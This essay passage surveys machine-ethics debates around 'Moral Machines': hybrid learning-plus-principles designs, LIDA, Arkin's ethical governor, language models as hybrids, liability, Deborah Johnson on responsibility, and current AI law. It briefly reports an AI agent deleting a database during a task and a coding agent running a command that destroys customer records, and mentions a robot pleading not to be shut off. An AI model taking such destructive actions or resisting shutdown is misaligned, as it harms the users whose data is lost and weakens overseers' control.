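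Allen's deeper criticism is that the developers "completely failed to consider" a hybrid of top-down methods and learning, which he had been recommending since 2000. They had rejected top-down methods because philosophers had argued about theories for centuries without settling anything, and they concluded that only learning would work. Allen's criticism is fair about the version he tried, but the team did experiment with a hybrid in its 2025 journal paper.

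### The hybrid

Allen describes a hybrid as a machine that continually evaluates itself. It works in four steps:

1. Training gives the machine a set of quick and basically sound reactions.
2. The machine acts on them, because there is rarely time to work out every consequence.
3. When it learns how things turned out, it reviews the outcome against explicit principles.
4. If it finds that it harmed someone or violated their rights, it retrains its reactions or revises its principles.

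Allen's example is borrowing a tool. Nobody would want a robot to obey "never borrow a tool without asking" in every case, because borrowing without asking is sometimes acceptable and may even be obligatory. A hospital courier robot, for instance, might take a ward's idle cart to deliver blood for an emergency, then learn an hour later that a nurse needed the cart for another patient. The robot might retrain itself to leave a message whenever it takes equipment, or it might decide that its principle about emergencies was too permissive and revise it.

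The last and hardest step is to tell whether a reaction or a principle is at fault when the two disagree. If the machine can revise a principle whenever it is inconvenient, the principle no longer works as a check. Allen admits that this is a very hard problem and says it may be where the project "slides down the slope into science fiction".

He calls the approach virtue-based because it resembles Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle thought that people become brave or generous by practicing until the right response is part of their character, and that they also need practical wisdom to see what a situation calls for. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that, on this view, giving a machine the right tendencies to react matters more than abstract theory. Allen adds that pride, regret and shame can strengthen or weaken those tendencies, as can a reasoned decision to live up to a principle. *How to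 build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) also proposes a virtue-based framework for machines.

### Supra-rational faculties and LIDA

Wallach and Allen count regret and shame among the supra-rational faculties, capacities beyond reasoning that also include social skill, consciousness and having a body. A care robot with every relevant rule could still do harm because it fails to recognize that a patient is frightened. Churchill thinks even an AI with greatly improved logic might not recognize an ethical issue, because people do this with emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reason. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) ask what consciousness contributes to moral decisions and whether machines would need it.

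Their most detailed answer uses LIDA, a cognitive architecture (a general design for how perception, memory, attention and action work together). Stan Franklin's group developed LIDA from IDA, a program that found new postings for US sailors. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen explain how LIDA could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for other decisions.

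LIDA runs in cycles of about 300 milliseconds. In each cycle it assembles a model of its situation, and parts of the model compete for attention. LIDA broadcasts the winning part to the rest of the system, which then selects an action. This follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which consciousness works like a broadcast within the mind. LIDA represents feelings as positive or negative values linked to people, things and situations, and these values make actions more or less likely. Most choices take only one cycle and involve no rules.

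Rules matter when a situation is new enough to need deliberation. Wallach and colleagues imagine an office worker who is tempted to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. In LIDA, a small program called a proposer brings the idea to attention and starts a timer. LIDA associates copying with stealing, so it retrieves the rule against stealing from memory. An objector program then raises the rule and stops the timer. A supporter program might restart it by adding that most of the work would be for the company. If the timer runs out before another objection comes up, LIDA goes ahead with the copying. Each restart allows a little less time, so the argument can't go on forever.

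With enough repetition, the rule becomes a habit and the temptation stops coming up. After LIDA acts, another program compares the result with what LIDA expected and strengthens or weakens the behavior. LIDA covers most of Allen's four steps but has no working way to revise its principles.

The timer can also let a strong desire outlast a weak objection, even when the objection is right, because proposals and objections both lose strength each time they come to attention. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is morally neutral and might act on strong impulses without considering other people. They had implemented only parts of it, and it had no theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and intend. LIDA is therefore a careful plan for a hybrid, and nobody has shown that it would behave well.

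### Arkin's governor and adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a more practical system for military robots. Its ethical governor checks any lethal action immediately before the robot takes it and can block it. Its ethical adaptor works afterward, updating the constraints on the robot's behavior if a review finds that the robot broke a rule. Allen says his own hybrid is closer to the adaptor than to the governor, because its review comes after the action.

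He sees a larger difference in the rules. Arkin treats the Geneva Conventions and other laws of war as known and fixed, so his robots neither interpret nor revise them. Allen thinks this is possible only because Arkin limits the robots to a well-defined battlefield and to enemies they can identify. Danielson considers such limits an advantage. Arkin can rely on rules that states have already agreed on and avoid disputes between moral theories. He can also leave out self-defense, because a robot is expendable and doesn't have to weigh its own survival against a civilian's.

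Applying fixed rules still takes judgment. The law forbids attacking civilians, but a robot has to decide whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender. Arkin's design leaves that decision to the systems that identify targets, so the governor can be no more reliable than the information they give it.

### Are language models hybrids?

Companies that make language models now use both kinds of method. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many examples of people praising, blaming and excusing one another. Then they train it on feedback about its answers, some of it based on written principles. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution for its model Claude and uses it in training.

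These models are hybrids in a loose sense, because explicit principles were used to correct their learned responses. Training turns those principles into further learned tendencies rather than separate rules like those in the double-effect program, so nobody can look up which principle produced a given answer. Although the constitution is easy to read, the model is as hard to explain as other bottom-up systems.

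A model can also reason about its principles before it answers, and some companies add a separate program that blocks harmful output. Both come before the action, like Arkin's governor. Allen's hybrid depends on feedback about what happens afterward, which a language model usually doesn't get. If someone follows its advice to confront their employer and loses their job, the model usually receives no report of it. Company staff collect reports of failures, retrain the model and rewrite the principles. So all four of Allen's steps take place, but people carry out much of the last two. The hybrid in the book's sense is the model together with the company that maintains it. This is arguably safer than a machine that revises its own principles, but the quality of the moral review then depends on what the company notices and chooses to correct.

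### Which of the book's doubts remain

Several of the technical doubts from that period are out of date. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that understanding words was among the biggest challenges for the best roboticists, and LIDA's designers put off language until they had implemented everything else. Wallach wrote in 2009 that learning algorithms could not learn even as well as very young children. Language models can now discuss moral problems fluently and draw on extensive knowledge of human psychology. They have also weakened Allen's objection that rules are too vague for a machine to apply. A model can reasonably interpret an instruction to respect bystanders even if nobody defines respect, although it may still misjudge a particular case.

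Other doubts have held up better. Faster computers still cannot work through the endless consequences of an action, and language models face conflicts between principles just as Asimov's robots did. Allen's worry that learned behavior is hard to explain applies more strongly to these models than to anything he could have examined in 2010. Wallach and colleagues also wondered whether a feeling represented only as a symbol or a number would carry its full weight in a machine's decision. That question is still open, even though language models can write fluently about grief.

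Churchill's worry about recognizing ethical issues is partly out of date. A current model will usually identify an ethical problem when asked whether an action raises one. Models have more trouble noticing the problem unprompted in the middle of a long task and then changing their next step because of it, as the deletion of Lemkin's database showed.

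## Responsibility, law and policy

The last chapter of *Moral Machines*, "Dangers, Rights, and Responsibilities", is about who should be held responsible for harm caused by autonomous machines and how governments should respond. It opens with invented headlines such as "Robots March on Washington Demanding Their Civil Rights". The long passages that Wallach (2010) read to a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons" are more cautious. He and Allen call some of their questions "futuristic compared to the aims of this book", so it is fairly easy to separate their recommendations from their speculation.

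### Liability, punishment and rights

The chapter begins with the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people, and the problem of keeping such machines friendly. Allen wrote in 2011 that he was skeptical about the Singularity. The chapter is more definite that a machine can make people safer overall and still kill some of them, a danger already foreseeable in 2009.

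Peter Norvig of Google imagines that machines drive half the cars in the United States and that annual road deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. He asks whether the car companies would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits. If human drivers still cause 21,000 deaths, half the old total, the machines cause the other 10,000, which makes them less than half as deadly as the drivers they replaced. But the 10,000 victims would be known and have lawyers, while nobody could identify the 11,000 people the machines had saved.

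Wallach and Allen consider accountability "a tricky but manageable issue". A drug that prevents many deaths from heart disease but kills a few patients raises the same problem, and drug companies manage it through insurance, regulation and legal precedent. Wallach and Allen expect robot manufacturers to rely on the same protections and ask legislatures for more. They are probably right about the manufacturers, but this is less reassuring for someone injured by a machine, who may have to prove that a defect caused a decision that even the engineers can't explain.

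The chapter also considers whether a court could hold the machine liable. An agent can be punished with pain only if it can feel pain, with prison only if it values freedom, and with a fine only if it owns property. Readers who think machines will never meet these conditions can reject machine liability and still accept the book's main argument. A chess program can win a tournament without getting credit for it, and a machine could make good moral decisions without being responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing future robots that can form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values. Even if that argument is sound, it doesn't help decide whom to sue over a machine that lacks those abilities.

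The passages on rights are mostly speculation. Wallach and Allen expect any movement for machine rights to grow slowly, as the animal rights movement did, and think rules protecting machines in research could start it. Marriage might be among the first rights legislatures debate, because humans would have a direct interest in it. A robot spouse might later seek to inherit property or make medical decisions for an incapacitated partner. Wallach and Allen also ask how anyone could tell whether people should honor a robot's plea not to be turned off.

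Wallach and Allen predict that legislatures will face demands to restrict or ban research on sophisticated AI long before any of this happens. Their advice to distinguish real social problems from those based on speculative projections is good but hard for officials to follow. Allen, for example, admits to the Carnegie Council that he would not have predicted a mass-market product like Apple's Siri so soon after the book, which had described the poor state of speech recognition.

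### Why trucks had data recorders and cars did not

Wallach and Allen warn that questions about accountability after the fact "do not provide obvious solutions to the primary technological challenge" (p. 204), which for them is building a machine that can assess its effects on sentient beings and choose accordingly. For example, deciding which company pays for a crash does not enable the next car to recognize a cyclist.

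Danielson replies that rules about responsibility can determine what engineers try to build. His example is the data recorder, or "black box". By 2009, airplanes and a growing number of trucks carried recorders, but few private cars did. He attributes the difference to ownership. A fleet operator may want evidence about how its drivers behaved, whereas people who drive their own cars have little reason to want a device that could supply evidence against them. Rental cars support his explanation, because their owners and drivers are also different people. An engineer who thinks only about making a recorder sturdy and accurate might therefore design one that nobody installs. Lawmakers can change this by requiring recorders, as the European Union has done for all new cars since July 2024.

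One reader of Allen's 2011 essay, who had run an engineering department for over thirty years, made a similar point more bluntly. The reader wrote that corporate attorneys and public relations consultants would make all these decisions, and that they would ask only about legal exposure, the cost of reducing it and the effect on sales.

Wallach and Allen are right that a liability rule doesn't show engineers how to build a moral machine. But it affects whether anyone will pay for the work and what the machine will be good at. A hospital that is liable whenever its courier robot bumps into someone will want a robot that stops at the slightest doubt. If the hospital is also liable when blood arrives too late, it will want a robot that can tell when stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

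### Does the phrase "moral agent" excuse people?

Critics worry that companies will blame their machines if everyone calls the machines moral agents. Wallach and Allen's definition does not justify this. They use "artificial moral agent" in its less demanding sense, which, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out, raises no questions of responsibility or rights. But customers and juries may never read the definition. Tigard, who starts from Allen and Wallach's claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable, observes that this may seem only to push the problem of responsibility back.

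*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on how people judge those who delegate morally sensitive decisions. The results suggest that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This supports the worry that people will use machines to evade responsibility, but the effect comes from delegation, so it might persist even if machines were no longer called "moral agents".

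Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Wallach told the Carnegie Council that when people and machines fail together, the people often get the blame because they are expected to adapt and make up for the machine's limits. A company could insist that humans are always responsible and then blame a nurse or safety driver. Holding people responsible protects the public only if those people had the power to prevent the harm.

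A more direct way to shift responsibility would be to make the machine a legal person. Wallach says most theorists agree that this is a small step once the law has granted personhood to corporations. He also thinks societies might slip into it through no-fault insurance and similar schemes, without ever deciding that machines are moral agents. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines can be morally responsible if companies can. He argues that artificial entities have an excuse even when they choose their actions, because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind those choices. Legal personhood would also work badly for machines in practice. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money, but a delivery robot with no money could not pay one, so making it a legal person would mainly protect its manufacturer.

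### Johnson on people, machines and responsibility

The philosopher Deborah Johnson has argued for many years that responsibility must stay with people. In *Computer systems* (2006), she sets out five conditions for an action:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something.
3. The mental states cause what the agent does.
4. The behavior has an effect on the world.
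5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

A computer that switches off a life-support machine can meet the last four conditions, if its internal states count as the cause. Johnson thinks no computer can meet the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both see a gun nearby, but only John decides to shoot her, and Johnson attributes the difference to his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. When considering whether unpredictable learning machines might also be free, she answers that nobody can know whether their unpredictability is like ours. Her answer is a reason to be unsure, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents.

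Johnson's argument about responsibility is stronger and doesn't depend on that conclusion. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a war. The mine went off without anyone's help, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but their decisions explain why it was there and why it exploded under a child's weight. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. She thinks this doesn't excuse them, because releasing something they don't fully understand was risky.

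This reasoning would apply even to a machine that was a moral agent. Employers can be liable for the negligence of their employees, who are full moral agents. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, similarly argue that designers keep strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can learn and meets other philosophers' conditions for moral agency. So one can accept Johnson's view of responsibility without accepting her view of machines.

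Andreas Matthias argued that some learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody has enough control over them to take responsibility for them fairly, and Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) replies that they conflate the decision to release a machine that people can't control with the separate decision to hold nobody responsible for it. The technology does not force the second decision. Strict liability, for instance, already makes people responsible for some outcomes they could not control. A gap would appear only if people chose it, and she thinks there are good reasons not to, since human responsibility keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

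She is right that the law can always make someone pay, but a company can be strictly liable without having done anything wrong. Compensation and a recall might be an adequate response to a car crash. If an autonomous weapon killed a village full of civilians, though, most people would also want to know who was to blame, and a finding of strict liability would not establish that.

Johnson's other point is about what engineers should design. She uses "technology" to mean the combination of machines, people, practices and knowledge, which she calls a sociotechnical system. She writes that treating the computer as an independent agent is "dangerous" because it separates the computer's behavior from the people who created and deployed it. It also encourages technological determinism, which discourages people from intervening. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes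 rules based on a similar view, drawn up by a group under the computer scientist Keith Miller. Under these rules, designers, developers and deployers share a responsibility that they can meet only by taking the surrounding sociotechnical system into account.

### Allen and Wallach's answer

Allen and Wallach responded to about half a dozen criticisms in "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" (2012). Allen told the Carnegie Council that in the chapter they said their book had already dealt in some way with every criticism except Johnson's. In response to hers, they conceded that they needed to say much more about the systems in which people and machines work together. Both say they took her challenge seriously, and it helped turn their later work toward collaboration between people and machines.

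Allen still doesn't go as far as Johnson. He accepts that the whole system matters but continues to think that better machines are a large part of the solution. His thinking changed when he noticed how often people adapt to machines without realizing it. A friend of his tried a Google program that guessed what users were drawing, and told him that it got better as she used it. The program wasn't learning during her session. It had shown her examples of drawings it recognized, and she had begun to draw like them.

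This kind of adaptation can hide a machine's weaknesses until someone who hasn't adapted to the machine encounters it. Wallach adds that engineers often respond to failures by giving the machine more autonomy, which makes its behavior harder to predict and leads to new failures.

Johnson's point improves Wallach and Allen's project more than it refutes it. A hospital might use a robot to bring patients medicine at night. The designers of the whole system would decide which nurse the robot calls, how quickly she has to come and who reviews the robot's mistakes. These decisions may prevent more harm than any moral reasoning inside the robot. But if a patient becomes distressed and the nurse is five minutes away, the robot has to do something in the meantime. Wallach and Allen set out to solve the problem of designing that response.

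### From weapons to the governance of technology

Wallach's policy views changed most on weapons. In a 2013 essay that ICRAC quotes, he compares autonomous weapons with biological weapons and rape, which just war theory treats as evil in themselves. His reasons are that machines lack the discrimination, empathy and sense of proportion needed to weigh civilian deaths against military aims, and that delegating life-and-death decisions to them is immoral because nobody can hold a machine responsible.

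Neither reason quite shows that the weapons are evil in themselves. A machine with good enough discrimination would overcome the first objection, as Arkin hopes his military robots will. Johnson replies to the argument from responsibility that the people who deploy a weapon can still answer for it. Wallach needs the further claim that a person should make the decision to kill, however well a machine could make it. Many people find this claim plausible, but it is a different argument from the first two.

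In the essay that ICRAC quotes, Wallach also calls for an international principle against letting machines make decisions that harm people. Taken literally, this would forbid a triage robot from choosing which patient to treat first, and it would rule out many of the machines that he and Allen wanted to give moral capacities. The principle is more convincing if it covers only machines that are meant to hurt people.

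In *A Dangerous Master* (2015, reissued in 2024), Wallach extends his argument to emerging technologies in general. He urges societies to look for inflection points, when they can change a technology's direction before too many people and companies depend on it. He also proposes coordinating committees that would monitor a field, point out gaps in oversight, and bring together regulators, companies and the public, but would not make rules themselves.

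Allen has taken a more psychological approach. With Brett Karlan, he studies how to bring wisdom, by which they mean understanding the limits of one's own knowledge, into the development of AI. He told the Carnegie Council that a product passes through five stages (conception, design, implementation, marketing and use) and that each needs its own safeguards. At the first stage, someone has to be present to point out that an idea that seems brilliant may not be. At the last, drivers of partly automated cars could practice in a simulator, as pilots do, for situations where the software is likely to fail. Allen doubts that carmakers want their customers to experience those risks, even virtually, or that the customers want the training.

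He also suggests occasionally surprising users so that they notice how little they understand a system that usually works. This might help more than an explanation after every decision, but the surprises would have to be harmless, which is hard to ensure in a moving car.

### Two present-day comparisons

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on checks before sale and on human oversight afterward. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage the risks, test the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. They often assess compliance themselves. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December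 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act therefore requires human accountability and acceptable behavior in tests, but no moral capacity in the machine. It also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, much like Danielson's data recorders. It mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is Allen's worry about users. Human oversight is least useful for systems that act too fast for anyone to step in, and these are the systems for which Wallach and Allen's case is strongest.

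Liability law requires human accountability. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and Hawley made a proposal on liability for AI agents in 2026. The 2025 bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. It doesn't require machines to have any moral capacity, but it could still encourage developers to build some in, because a court deciding whether a design is defective may ask whether a safer one was available. If some coding agents reliably recognize that a command would destroy a customer's records and stop to ask, a developer whose agent runs the command will find its design harder to defend.
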